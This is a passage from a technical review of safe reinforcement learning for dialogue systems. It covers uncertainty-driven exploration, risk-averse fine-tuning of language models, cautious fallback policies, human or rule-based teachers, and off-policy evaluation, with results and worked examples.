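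A dialogue system may also be unsure what the caller just said, which is usually easier to fix because the system can ask. *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking* (2021) reports that policies given the state tracker's uncertainty as an input performed better and more robustly with both simulated and human users. In *ConvLab-3* (2022), a policy trained with this information asked the user for details significantly more often than one trained without it. But each extra question may itself be risky with an impatient caller.

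### Exploring where the estimates are uncertain

Dialogue researchers have mostly used uncertainty to decide which actions to try. *Gaussian processes for POMDP-based dialogue manager optimisation* (Gašić and Young, 2014) models the Q-function as a *Gaussian process*. The method assumes that similar situations have similar values, so a result in one situation also informs the estimates for similar ones. For each action it gives a mean $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(s,a)$, which is large where the system has little data.

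Suppose three actions have these estimates, with invented numbers: confirming has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, an open question 9 and 3, and ending the call −5 and 4. There are several ways to use them:

- Occasionally take the action with the largest standard deviation. Here that means ending the call.
- Take the action with the highest $\hat{Q} + c\,\hat\sigma$. With $c = 1$, the totals are 11, 12 and −1, so the system tries the open question.
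- Draw a random value from each action's distribution and take the highest, a method known as *Thompson sampling*. The system then tries the open question a little over a third of the time and almost never ends the call.

*Uncertainty management for on-line optimisation of a POMDP-based large-scale spoken dialogue system* (Daubigney, Gašić and colleagues, 2011) compares the first two rules on a simulated tourist-information service. During learning, the rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty earned a reward of about 12 per dialogue, compared with about 10 for the rule that occasionally picks the most uncertain action. It needed about 150 dialogues to reach a quality that took the other rule 600. Daubigney and colleagues acknowledge that bad actions become rarer but don't disappear. The size of the bonus also matters. With their setting of $c = 12$, ending the call in the invented example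 would score 43, barely below the open question's 45.

In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, Gašić, Breslin and colleagues (2013) used Thompson sampling with real callers, whom they recruited online and paid to find restaurants in Cambridge. They collected 1,274 training dialogues and learned from the 1,081 in which the caller's verdict agreed with an objective check. Conventional methods typically needed 100,000 to a million dialogues to train a policy.

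| Training | Test dialogues | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 dialogues with real callers | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |
| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |

Longer training on the simulator seemed to make the policy worse with people, possibly because it had overfitted to the simulator. All three policies used a Gaussian process, so the comparison shows the benefit of learning from real callers more than the benefit of uncertainty estimates. In a separate simulated test, Thompson sampling earned much more reward during training than ε-greedy exploration, but its final policies were only slightly better.

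Gaussian processes require a lot of computation as data accumulate, so researchers have tried to get the same benefit from neural networks. A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and the system can explore by drawing one set of weights before each action. Lipton, Li and colleagues (2017), in *BBQ-Networks*, trained such a network with a method called Bayes by Backprop. With it, the system learned much faster than with ε-greedy exploration and several other strategies. An earlier version, *BBQ-Networks* (2016), describes the test as two variants of a film-booking task and notes that ε-greedy exploration tends to fail when rewards are rare and there are many actions.

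Tegho, Budzianowski and Gašić (2017), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Efficient Neural Network-based Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, compared five ways of getting uncertainty estimates from a neural network on simulated restaurant searches, averaging over three runs. Only Bayes by Backprop came close to the Gaussian process. An ensemble of networks and two versions of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, learned no faster than plain ε-greedy exploration.

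They also trained every policy with errors in 15% of the user's input and tested it with errors in 45%, to roughly simulate a caller the system understands badly. The Gaussian process did best, with Bayes by Backprop close behind. Of the other methods, only the ordinary network with ε-greedy exploration caught up, and only at the end of training.

*Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management* (2017) says that Gaussian processes did relatively poorly in an earlier comparison because the system there did not use the uncertainty estimate to guide exploration. This explanation is a further sign that the estimate itself helps.

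None of this directly protects an unusual newcomer. The standard deviation measures how precisely the system has estimated an action's average value over all callers so far, and it shrinks even if callers react in opposite ways. As Gašić and colleagues note, the variance in their model depends only on the points visited in training. A situation in which half the callers hung up can therefore look as certain as one in which nobody did. These rules are also optimistic, because they favour actions that might turn out well. A cautious policy would subtract the uncertainty and choose the action with the highest $\hat{Q} - c\,\hat\sigma$. In the invented example, it would confirm, but it would then learn little about the open question.

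### Training a language model on its worst replies

CVaR has been used to fine-tune language models. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximises the average score that a reward model gives to the replies. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, gradually restrict training to the lowest-scoring replies. In each round, the model replies to a batch of prompts, a reward model scores the replies, and only the worst $B_0$ of the $B$ replies are used in the update. At first $B_0 = B$, so that the model can also learn from good replies, and $B_0$ then falls steadily to $\alpha B$.

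The tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which had to continue film reviews positively or complete internet comments without toxicity. The scores below are for the most negative or toxic prompts, and higher is better. Scores for the two fine-tuning methods are averages over three training runs.

| Task | GPT-2 | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
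| Comments (Jigsaw) | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The gains on toxicity are large compared with the variation between runs. The gain on reviews is less certain because the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51. The risk-averse model was also slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, with a perplexity of 47.4 against 44.3 (lower is better). A single run on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, improved the score on the worst review prompts from −1.51 to −1.11.

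A better score did not always mean a better answer. In one printed example, the user calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues the text by calling the acting fantastic. That meets the goal of the exercise but would not help someone writing a bad review.

This method needs a new training run for each risk level. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make $\alpha$ an input, much as a budgeted policy does with its budget. They trained one model on tails of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it on the levels in between. The table compares it with models trained for a single level with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The comparison uses Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Higher is again better.

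| Average score over | Trained on worst 10% | Trained on worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, worst 20% of replies | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Harmlessness, worst 80% of replies | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Film reviews, worst 20% of replies | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews, worst 80% of replies | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Training took about 8% longer than for a single model with a fixed risk level. An untrained model did badly when asked in words to observe a risk level, scoring 0.98 on the worst 20% of the harmlessness test. The main results come from automatic scoring models, and the additional check used another language model as the judge, so it is unknown whether people would agree with the scores.

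Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of harm instead of choosing one tail. Their constraint is *first-order stochastic dominance*: for every level of harm, the new policy should be no more likely to exceed it than a reference policy is. Every quantile of harm, and CVaR at every $\alpha$, is then no worse than under the reference policy. They also weight the quantiles to control a broad class of related risk measures. But if the only harm is a hang-up, the constraint reduces to comparing two average hang-up rates, so it is more useful for harms that vary in severity.

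All three methods measure risk over text, but they define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues pick the worst answers from a whole batch, so hard prompts get more attention. Liu and colleagues take the worst replies to each prompt and then average over prompts, so easy prompts can offset hard ones. Neither approach identifies users who repeatedly receive bad replies.

### Are tail measures too cautious, and do they need too much data?

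Among 2,000 callers, the 5% limit for every type prevents 79 hang-ups but loses 191 successes compared with sending everyone to the keypad. Patient callers have 222 fewer successes and impatient callers have about 31 more. A company could reasonably call this overcautious. Liu and colleagues warn that too much caution can make a model less helpful or varied. They don't settle how to choose $\alpha$, which other fields set by regulation or by comparing several values.

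The keypad loss would disappear if the system could tell callers apart, so working on distinguishing them may be better than loosening the limit. Caution also doesn't always make results much worse on broader measures. In Liu and colleagues' harmlessness test, the model trained on its worst 10% of replies did better than the one trained on 90%, even on the broad 80% measure. On film reviews, the 10% model did worse on that measure, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

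Getting enough data is a harder problem. A 5% tail leaves only 50 cases in 1,000, and a policy that rarely fails provides few failures to learn from. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by training a second sampler to find low-scoring outputs more often, which gives the main model more updates from rare failures. This works for text because a program can generate and score any number of bad replies before anyone sees them. The designers of a telephone system can't produce more impatient callers this way unless their simulator already models such people correctly, and collecting more failures from real callers means losing those callers.

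## Does it help to let a cautious policy or a teacher handle the first dialogues?

A system that is still learning makes most of its mistakes early, so its first users face most of them. One remedy is to let something more dependable run the conversation at first. That could be a deliberately cautious policy, a policy that worked for an earlier user, or a teacher who steps in when needed. In simulations, teachers have prevented most of the early failures, while ε-safe, a method that starts with a cautious policy, showed no measurable benefit.

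### ε-safe: a cautious policy in the mix

Carrara and colleagues designed ε-safe as an extension of ε-greedy exploration. Before each action, the system randomly picks one of three policies: the greedy policy learned so far, an exploratory policy, or a safe policy that the designers supply in advance. The safe policy can be handwritten or learned with a large penalty for hang-ups. The system uses Q-learning, which updates the estimate for whatever action the system took, so the greedy policy also learns from actions the safe policy chose.

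They expected that fewer new users would hang up and never return, and that the system would learn faster because more of its early dialogues would succeed.

Carrara and colleagues tested ε-safe on a simple version of the speech-or-keypad task. The system asks for each slot in a fixed order and can repeat a question by speech or by keypad. At the end it reads back a summary, and if anything is wrong, it clears the form and starts again. Each simulated user's probability of hanging up at a keypad request comes from a half-Gaussian distribution. The researchers wrote two policies to transfer. When an answer has a recognition score below 0.5, the safe policy repeats the question by speech and the unsafe one asks for the keypad. They ran ε-safe with each policy on ten random users for 1,000 dialogues, and repeated the experiment ten times.

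Both versions learned equally fast. Their success rates differed slightly, but their overall score, which also accounts for dialogue length, was the same.

This is evidence against faster learning, but it is little evidence about dropout. The plots show only the greedy policy, so they measure what the system had learned, not how many users hung up while it was learning. Carrara and colleagues state that the safe version keeps users in the dialogue by avoiding the keypad, but they give no count of hang-ups. They also compared two transferred policies only with each other, not with ordinary ε-greedy exploration. Carrara had planned to use a learned budgeted policy as the safe policy, but he tried simpler policies first and stopped when they brought no advantage.

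Carrara suspects that his model of hang-ups was too simple. One likely problem is that a simulated user's hang-up probability never changes. As in the earlier keypad example, the system learns nothing about a new caller's patience from calls handled by speech. When it finally tries the keypad, an impatient caller is as likely to hang up as on the first call, so the cautious phase has only postponed the loss. Cautious calls can do more than this only if they teach the system something about the caller or make the caller more tolerant. Carrara argues that the first interactions are crucial for gaining a user's trust, which would be a reason to expect more tolerance later, but his simulation did not model trust.

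Choosing a policy separately for every action also weakens the protection. Suppose the system follows the safe policy on 80% of turns and otherwise picks one of its four actions at random, with equal probability, as an untrained policy might. It requests the keypad on 5% of turns, so a ten-turn call has a 40% chance of containing at least one such request. Using the safe policy for the whole call would remove that risk, but the system would learn nothing about how this caller responds to the keypad.

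### Starting from a policy that suited someone else

A single cautious policy treats all new users alike. Genevay and Laroche (2016), in *Transfer Learning for User Adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, instead look for an earlier user whose policy also works for the new user. They treat the search as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines while losing as little as possible on the others. Each machine, or arm, is a policy learned from one earlier user, and playing it means letting that policy run a whole dialogue.

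The system tries every policy once. After that, it picks the policy $k$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_k}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the policy's average return with this user so far, $n_k$ is the number of dialogues it has run, $n$ is the total number of dialogues, and $\rho$ sets the amount of exploration. Suppose that $\rho = 1$, one policy has averaged 5.0 over eight dialogues, and another has averaged 4.5 over two. Their totals are 5.54 and 5.57, so the second gets the next call because the system knows less about it.

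After 50 dialogues, the system trains a personal policy on the new user's dialogues and the most successful policy's old training data. It keeps an old record only if the new user's data has no record of the same action in a similar situation. The actions missing from the new user's data tend to be ones that went badly with the earlier user, so the system can learn from the old records to avoid them without first trying them on the new user.

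Genevay and Laroche tested the method on a version of the appointment game with 30 possible times, using five earlier and five new simulated users. Four of the new users accept only their favourite times and leave if the system insists on a time they have refused. The fifth accepts and refuses at random. The table uses the published scores to show how much the system would lose by trying each policy once. The last column shows the policy learned on the earlier user who was hardest to serve, a picky one whose recognition scores did not indicate errors.

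| New user | Best policy | Worst policy | Average of one try each | Policy from the hardest earlier user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a fifth of times, fairly clear scores | 5.38 | 2.70 | 4.13 | 5.12 |
| Accepts a fifth of times, uninformative scores | 4.57 | 2.28 | 2.94 | 4.57 |
| Accepts a tenth of times, fairly clear scores | 4.64 | 2.02 | 3.42 | 4.64 |
| Accepts a third of times, very clear scores | 6.41 | 3.60 | 4.98 | 4.84 |
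| Accepts at random, fairly clear scores | 5.10 | 3.80 | 4.61 | 3.80 |
| Mean | 5.22 | 2.88 | 4.02 | 4.59 |

The bandit's first five calls average 4.02, while the policy from the hardest earlier user averages 4.59 and never drops below 3.80. The designers could have picked that policy in advance, because its lowest score on the five earlier users was 3.96 and no other policy's lowest score was above 2.77. The appointment game therefore offers some support for using the same careful policy for every user's first call and then searching for a better one. This would hurt the random user, for whom the careful policy is the worst of the five.

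Over the first 1,000 dialogues, the full method earned an average of 5.24 per dialogue across 100 runs, compared with 4.98 for learning from scratch. Results improved for all five new users, by 0.10 to 0.51. The difference was largest at the start, when the system without transfer was acting at random. Using the old data without the filter reduced the average to 5.07.

Choosing the earlier user by similarity worked less well than trying out policies. It averaged 5.15 and did slightly worse than no transfer for the random user. Similarity is hard to measure because statistics such as how often someone accepts a proposal depend on what the system proposed. It is easier to measure when the relevant difference is audible. Genevay and Laroche cite Casanueva and colleagues (2015), whose system used voice to match speakers with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech hard to understand. Collecting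 a voice sample also avoids the risk of a failed call that comes with trying an unsuitable policy.

With 100 earlier users, trying each policy once would take 100 calls, so Carrara and colleagues reduce the collection to five representatives. They measure the distance between two policies by sampling situations, counting those in which the policies choose different actions, and taking the square root of the count. Policies that disagree in 9 of 100 situations are 3 apart. One method selects five existing policies that are close to all the others. Another sorts the policies into five clusters and trains one new policy per cluster on that cluster's pooled dialogues.

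They tried both methods on 500 simulated newcomers, using 25 dialogues to choose a representative and then retraining six times, with 25 more dialogues after each round. For handcrafted users, both methods clearly beat a generic policy trained on 12 dialogues from each of the 100 earlier users. For users modelled on real people, only the length of the dialogues improved. The differences were small in both cases. The published charts of task completion run from 99% to 100%, and the charts of scores span only 0.2 points. The 100 human-derived users were also variations on only four people. Shorter dialogues are not always a good sign, since the system that learned from scratch sometimes ended dialogues early through random actions.

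Carrara calls his procedure heavily engineered and hard to tune. His review also describes PETAL, a simpler method by Mo and colleagues (2018). It splits each person's Q-function into a common part, learned from earlier users, and a personal part, learned from that person's dialogues. Mo and colleagues tested it on simulated users and on real coffee-order data.

All these methods need many dialogues per person. Someone who books a table once a week would take almost a year to complete Genevay and Laroche's 50 trial dialogues. Such methods suit a voice assistant at home better than a booking line, where most callers would already have been harmed by the time their trial period ended.

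### A teacher who steps in

A human operator could help from the first call. *On-line Dialogue Policy Learning with Companion Teaching* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2017) adds a teacher to the usual pair of system and user. The idea comes from call centres, where staff already see the system's database results and often choose from suggested replies. The teacher sees the same summary of the dialogue as the policy and can intervene at any turn. *A Survey on Dialog Management* (2020) describes both this method and a related one, in which the system recommends four replies to a customer-service expert in each round.

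The teacher can help in several ways:

- With *critic advice*, the system acts and the teacher adds a small reward or penalty. This speeds up learning, but the user has already experienced the mistake.
- With *example actions*, the teacher chooses the action and the system carries it out. The user avoids the mistake, and the system learns from the result as if it had made the choice itself. This takes more of the teacher's time.
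- The *combined strategy* uses example actions and also trains a second model to predict what the teacher would do. When the teacher is away, the system earns extra reward for agreeing with the prediction and loses reward for disagreeing.

In the combined strategy, the extra reward is at most 1 point, the same size as the penalty per turn, and the system multiplies it by the model's confidence. If the model predicts with 80% confidence that the teacher would confirm an answer, confirming adds 0.8 to the reward and any other action subtracts 0.8. After the turn penalty, the net reward is −0.2 for confirming and −1.8 for anything else.

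Chen and colleagues tested these strategies on simulated restaurant searches. A previously trained policy with a success rate of 78% served as the teacher and could intervene in the first 1,500 turns. With the combined strategy, the average success rate during training stayed above 70%. Example actions alone protected users about equally well. Success during training includes the turns that the teacher handled, so they also tested the learned policy alone. After 500 dialogues with the combined strategy, it succeeded nearly 70% of the time, about 10% more than with example actions alone.

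### When should the system ask for help?

Using all the teacher's time at the start is wasteful, because many early dialogues would succeed anyway. Chang and colleagues let the system decide when to ask. Two of their rules look at the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in the current state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Under one rule, the system asks for help when the gap is above 5, because a large gap means that a bad choice would have serious consequences. Under another, it asks when the gap is below 10, because a small gap means that it rates its options almost equally. A state with a gap of 7 triggers both rules.

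Chang and colleagues' own rule predicts failure. Their network splits the Q-value into the turn penalties still to come and the expected reward for success, which shows whether a low value means a long dialogue or a doomed one. Let $T(s_t)$ be the expected success reward at turn $t$. The system asks for help when

$$T(s_t) < \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w}^{t-1} T(s_j),$$

that is, when the prediction is low compared with its average over the last $w$ turns. A moving average copes better than a fixed threshold with the changing scale of a network's predictions early in training.

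The experiments used $\alpha = 1.2$ and $w = 25$. If the recent average is 20 out of 30 points, the system asks for help whenever its prediction is below 24, which corresponds to an 80% chance of success. It therefore skips the teacher only when it predicts a score at least 20% above its recent average. In Chang and colleagues' example of a caller who quits after being asked to repeat everything, this rule would bring in the teacher at the third turn.

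### The Risk Index and the Hitting Time

To compare these rules, Chang and colleagues measured both the harm done during training and the time that training took. The *Risk Index*, which an earlier section introduced, is the area between the required success rate and the training curve wherever the curve is too low. Suppose the requirement is 65% and the system succeeds on 45% of its first 200 dialogues, 60% of the next 400 and 70% after that. Then

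$$\text{RI} = (0.65-0.45)\times 200 + (0.65-0.60)\times 400 = 40 + 20 = 60 .$$

The later dialogues neither add to the index nor cancel the earlier failures. A policy that succeeded on only 5% of its first 100 dialogues and then met the requirement would also score 60. The two histories are equally risky by this index, although in the second almost everyone in a small group had a terrible call. The index also cannot show whether the failures fell mostly on one kind of user.

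The *Hitting Time* is the number of dialogues that the policy needs to reach a target success rate $\tau$, here 70%. Because success rates fluctuate, Chang and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to the test results,

$$f(t) = a - b\,e^{-(t/c)^2},$$

where $a$ is the final success rate, $b$ is the total improvement and $c$ sets the pace. Solving $f(t) = \tau$ gives

$$\text{HT} = c\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{b}{a-\tau}} .$$

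A policy that starts at 45% and ends at 75%, with $c = 2{,}000$, has a Hitting Time of $2{,}000 \times \sqrt{\ln(0.30/0.05)}$, or about 2,680 dialogues. If the curve levels off below 70%, the policy has no Hitting Time.

The table gives the results with a limit of 1,000 teacher turns, averaged over eight runs. Lower is better throughout.

| When the teacher helps | Risk Index, critic advice | Risk Index, example actions | Risk Index, combined | Hitting Time, combined |
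|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start until the turns run out | 98.5 | 110.6 | 56.1 | 4,355 |
| At random, on 60% of turns | 193.4 | 102.4 | 65.5 | 2,979 |
| When a mistake would be expensive | 230.8 | 121.7 | 66.0 | 3,769 |
| When the options look similar | 183.5 | 95.8 | 44.5 | 3,300 |
| When the system predicts failure | 154.4 | 86.2 | 53.6 | 2,798 |
| Options look similar and failure predicted | 131.6 | 101.8 | 54.6 | 2,702 |
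| Never | 202.9 | 202.9 | 202.9 | 3,204 |

The combined strategy was the safest whatever the timing. At its best, it cut the Risk Index by 78%, or roughly 158 fewer failures, with at most 1,000 turns of teaching. That is one failure avoided for about every six turns of teaching. Small differences, such as 53.6 versus 54.6, probably mean little with only eight runs.

Critic advice helped much less, and advice on high-stakes decisions was worse than no teacher. This rule calls for help when the values of the options differ widely. An untrained network gives all its options similar values, so the rule rarely brings in the teacher at first, when users need help most. Chang and colleagues observed that it was slow to use up the teacher's time.

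Safer training was sometimes slower. Combined teaching from the start protected early users well but took 1,151 more dialogues to reach 70% than no teaching. The safest arrangement was also slightly slower than no teaching. Only the failure-prediction rule shortened the Hitting Time with all three strategies. With example actions, alone or combined, it also used only part of the teacher's time.

When only 30% of users reported whether their dialogue had succeeded, the lowest Risk Index was 155, more than three times the lowest with full feedback. The policy that scored 155 needed about 8,400 dialogues to reach a 70% success rate. A service with little feedback would therefore have to keep its teacher longer or accept many more failures.

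### Letting the network's certainty decide

Human teachers are expensive, but written rules can run on every call at almost no cost. In *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN*, Chen and colleagues replaced the human with three rules for restaurant search: confirm a doubtful value, offer a restaurant once at least one value is likely enough, and otherwise ask for another value. These rules succeed 69.5% of the time, so the system has to rely on them at first and then learn to do better without them.

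The learner is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. It applies *dropout*, the random switching-off described earlier, to 20% of the units in each hidden layer. At each turn, the system runs the network 32 times, switching off different units each time, and counts how often each action has the highest Q-value. If confirming has the highest Q-value in 24 of the 32 runs, the system chooses to confirm, with a certainty of 0.75.

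The system averages this certainty over all turns of a dialogue and then over a window of recent dialogues. The further the average is below a set threshold, the more often the rules choose the action. The system also receives a reward of 0.05 when its action matches the rules and a penalty of 0.05 when it doesn't. Once the average has stayed above the threshold for a whole window of dialogues, both kinds of teaching stop for good.

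The system stores experiences generated by the rules separately from its own and trains on them less as its certainty grows. Otherwise, it would keep imitating dialogues in which the rules worked only moderately well.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with several others over 10,000 simulated dialogues and averaged the results over 40 runs. *Safety loss* is the same kind of area as the Risk Index, but with a required success rate of 69.5%. *Efficiency loss* weights the shortfall from 74.9% by the dialogue's number, so later shortfalls count more.

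| Method | Safety loss | Efficiency loss (×10,000) | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep Q-network, no teacher | 1,043.3 | 534.7 | 68.4% |
| Dropout network, one run per decision, no teacher | 321.4 | 249.1 | 70.9% |
| Dropout network, 32 votes per decision, no teacher | 258.0 | 75.6 | 74.9% |
| Actor-critic network, pre-trained on 500 rule-based dialogues | 176.9 | 205.4 | 72.6% |
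| Rules teach the first 500 dialogues | 48.8 | 58.0 | 75.1% |
| Fading teacher, one shared memory | 30.6 | 62.6 | 74.9% |
| Fading teacher, separate memories | 18.6 | 53.5 | 75.1% |

Without a teacher, dropout alone removed more than two thirds of the ordinary network's safety loss. Adding voting lowered the loss slightly more and raised the final success rate from 70.9% to 74.9%. The gain from dropout may depend on the set-up, since Tegho and colleagues, in the comparison described earlier, found that dropout learned no faster than ε-greedy exploration. Adding the fading teacher cut the loss from 258 to under 19. The fading teacher also did better than a fixed teaching period of 500 dialogues, and the learner still ended up performing much better than the rules.

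Pre-training, like teaching, lets the system learn from the rules' dialogues before it takes over. But the pre-trained system's success rate fell sharply once reinforcement learning began, so users would have had more failed dialogues during that period. Chen and colleagues suggest that imitating mediocre rules had left the network at a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change improves, so performance had to drop before it could improve.

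The learned policy also exposed faults in the rules. Where the rules would have offered a restaurant, it often asked for the area first. Chen and colleagues added a rule to ask for the area when the search had only one other value, and success rose from 69.5% to 74.9%. Revising the confirmation rule as well raised it to 75.3%, compared with 76.7% for the learned policy they had analysed. If a few readable rules can come that close, a company could let a policy learn in simulation, use it to improve the rules, and expose real callers only to rules that someone has checked. However, the new rules lengthened the average dialogue from 4.6 to 5.0 turns, which might not suit an impatient caller.

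### When the fallback is wrong for this caller

A fallback limits the harm from an untrained policy, but it has faults of its own. The safe policy in ε-safe repeats a spoken question until the recognition score reaches 0.5. If the recogniser works poorly with someone's accent and only one answer in five scores that high, the caller hears each question five times on average. This caller might much prefer the keypad. The policy is cautious only in avoiding the one action its designers thought dangerous.

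Whether a cautious start helps also depends on what callers do after hanging up. In the keypad example, suppose each newcomer intends to call twenty times. If people always call back after hanging up, using the keypad every time gives an average of 19.1 successes per person, compared with 17.0 for speech. If everyone who hangs up leaves for good, the keypad gives 15.5 and speech still gives 17.0. In that case, using speech for the first five calls and the keypad afterwards gives 16.5, because the same people still leave, but a little later. To decide how cautious to be, a company therefore needs data on how many callers return after hanging up, which ordinary logs of single calls may not contain.

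A biased teacher can continue to influence the policy after it has left. In the combined strategy, the prediction model continues to reward agreement with the teacher. If the model assigns a 90% probability to the teacher choosing a particular action, that action has an advantage of 1.8 points over any other. Since success earns 30 points, another action would have to raise the chance of success by more than 6 percentage points, other things being equal, before the policy adopted it. This helps with most callers but delays the correction for someone the teacher misjudges. Example actions alone carry less of this risk, because the system observes the user's response and scores the teacher's choice by the result.

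The certainty rule in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN* has a different weakness with unknown users. It averages over recent dialogues, so it measures how certain the policy is with callers in general. An unusual caller who arrives after the teaching has ended gets no help, even if the 32 votes split evenly on every turn. Chang and colleagues' rules check each state separately and could trigger help for such a caller if the teacher still has time left. Neither method helps if the system is confidently wrong, as it may be with a person who behaves like everyone else until they hang up.

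Rules and learning can also be combined without switching between them. Chen and colleagues cite Williams (2008), in which rules select the permissible actions at each turn and the learned policy chooses among them. This protects users at every stage of learning, but if the rules exclude the best action for a particular caller, the system can never find it. For language models, *SocraticPO* (2026) has a teacher comment on failed attempts during training and uses a reward that encourages the model to rely less on help over time. This addresses the burden on the teacher, but not the risk to a user in a live conversation.

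The companion-teaching results probably overstate how well a human teacher would do. Chang and colleagues' simulated teacher had already learned the task, whereas a human operator meets an unfamiliar caller with no such preparation. It also answered at once and gave consistent advice, while real operators may be busy with another call or disagree with one another. Both companion-teaching papers propose trials with human teachers as the next step. A human might do better than the simulation in one respect, because an operator listening to the call could hear that the caller was losing patience, while the simulated teacher worked from the same summary of the dialogue as the learner.

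## Can a policy be tested before it meets real users?

A teacher or a cautious first policy limits the damage while a system learns from live calls. Knowing beforehand how a new policy will behave with users would be better still. A company can test the policy on recorded conversations from an older system or on a simulated user. Either test covers only the users who were recorded or simulated.

### Reweighting old dialogues

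*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from dialogues that a different policy conducted. The usual tool is *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to recorded dialogues that the new policy would have been likelier to produce. If $\pi_b$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one, the estimated return is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})} .$$

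The formula needs no model of the user. Both policies face the same callers, so the probabilities of the callers' replies cancel out of the ratio.

Reweighting recorded calls works well for a single decision. In the keypad example, if the old policy asked for the keypad on 20% of calls and the new one will on 80%, each recorded keypad call gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each speech call a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In 1,000 recordings, about 191 of the 200 keypad calls and 680 of the 800 speech calls succeeded. The estimate is (191 × 4 + 680 × 0.25)/1,000, or 93.4%, close to the new policy's true success rate of 93.5%.

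Over a long conversation, the weights multiply. If the old system chose at random between two actions on each of ten turns, and the new policy always makes a fixed choice, a recording that matches the new policy on every turn gets a weight of $2^{10}$ = 1,024. All other recordings get a weight of zero, so only about ten in 10,000 have any weight. If the new policy's true success rate is 70%, an estimate from 10,000 recordings has a standard error of 27 percentage points. Reducing that to two points would take about 1.8 million recordings, whereas 525 live calls would give the same precision.

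Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ helps, because the estimate is then the success rate among the matching calls, but the error is still about 15 points. NJFun's developers did choose at random during training, but if a typical call involved six such choices, only about five of their 311 dialogues would match any given policy throughout. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data needed by improvement methods of this kind grow exponentially with the length of the task.

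Unusual callers are barely represented in such an estimate. If 5% of the 10,000 callers were impatient, there is a 61% chance that none of them is among the ten or so that count. There are also no recordings to reweight for an action the old system never took, so logs from a handwritten system that always does the same thing contain no evidence about the alternatives.

### No worse than the system it replaces

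A company may not need to know exactly how good a new policy is, as long as it is no worse than the current one. *Safe policy improvement* makes this precise. If $\rho$ is a policy's expected return, the requirement is

$$\Pr\bigl(\rho(\pi) \ge \rho(\pi_b) - \zeta\bigr) \ge 1-\delta .$$

With a margin of $\zeta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the company accepts a one-in-twenty chance that the new policy earns more than one point less per dialogue than the old one.

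Laroche and colleagues' method, *baseline bootstrapping*, changes the old policy only where there is enough data to justify it. It counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold $N$, the new policy copies the old one's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those at or above the threshold.

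The table applies this to one state with 100 recorded visits and a threshold of 25. The values and probabilities come from an example by Laroche and colleagues, but the action names and counts are invented.

| Action | Times tried | Estimated value | Old policy | New policy | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a restaurant at once | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Repeat the question by speech | 40 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
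| Ask for the keypad | 30 | 3 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Transfer to an operator | 20 | 4 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Ordinary fitted-Q would transfer every caller, because that action has the highest estimate. Suppose the 20 recorded transfers were lucky and transferring is really worth only 1.0 in this state. The old policy is then worth 2.0 and the new policy 2.4. The looser variant can make a rarely tried action less likely, but never more likely. It has no proof of safety, though in most of the experiments it was safer and better than the strict version.

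The proof for the strict version gives a margin of

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{the estimated gain over the baseline},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. For a system of NJFun's size, with 62 states, two actions, returns between −1 and 1, $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term falls to 0.1 only when $N$ reaches about 66 million. Nobody has that many recordings of every action in every state. In the experiments, thresholds of 10 or 20 were usually enough, so in practice $N$ is a setting to tune, and the evidence that it works comes from tests and not from the theorem.

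Those tests are fairly convincing for the setting they cover. Laroche and colleagues used a small grid where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6, and repeated the process of generating a data set and training policies on it 100,000 times. Ordinary learning from the recordings improved the average but sometimes produced catastrophic policies, even from large data sets, because a few actions appeared only once or twice. The looser variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was bad, though, ordinary learning was also safe, and it did better than the cautious approach on small data sets.

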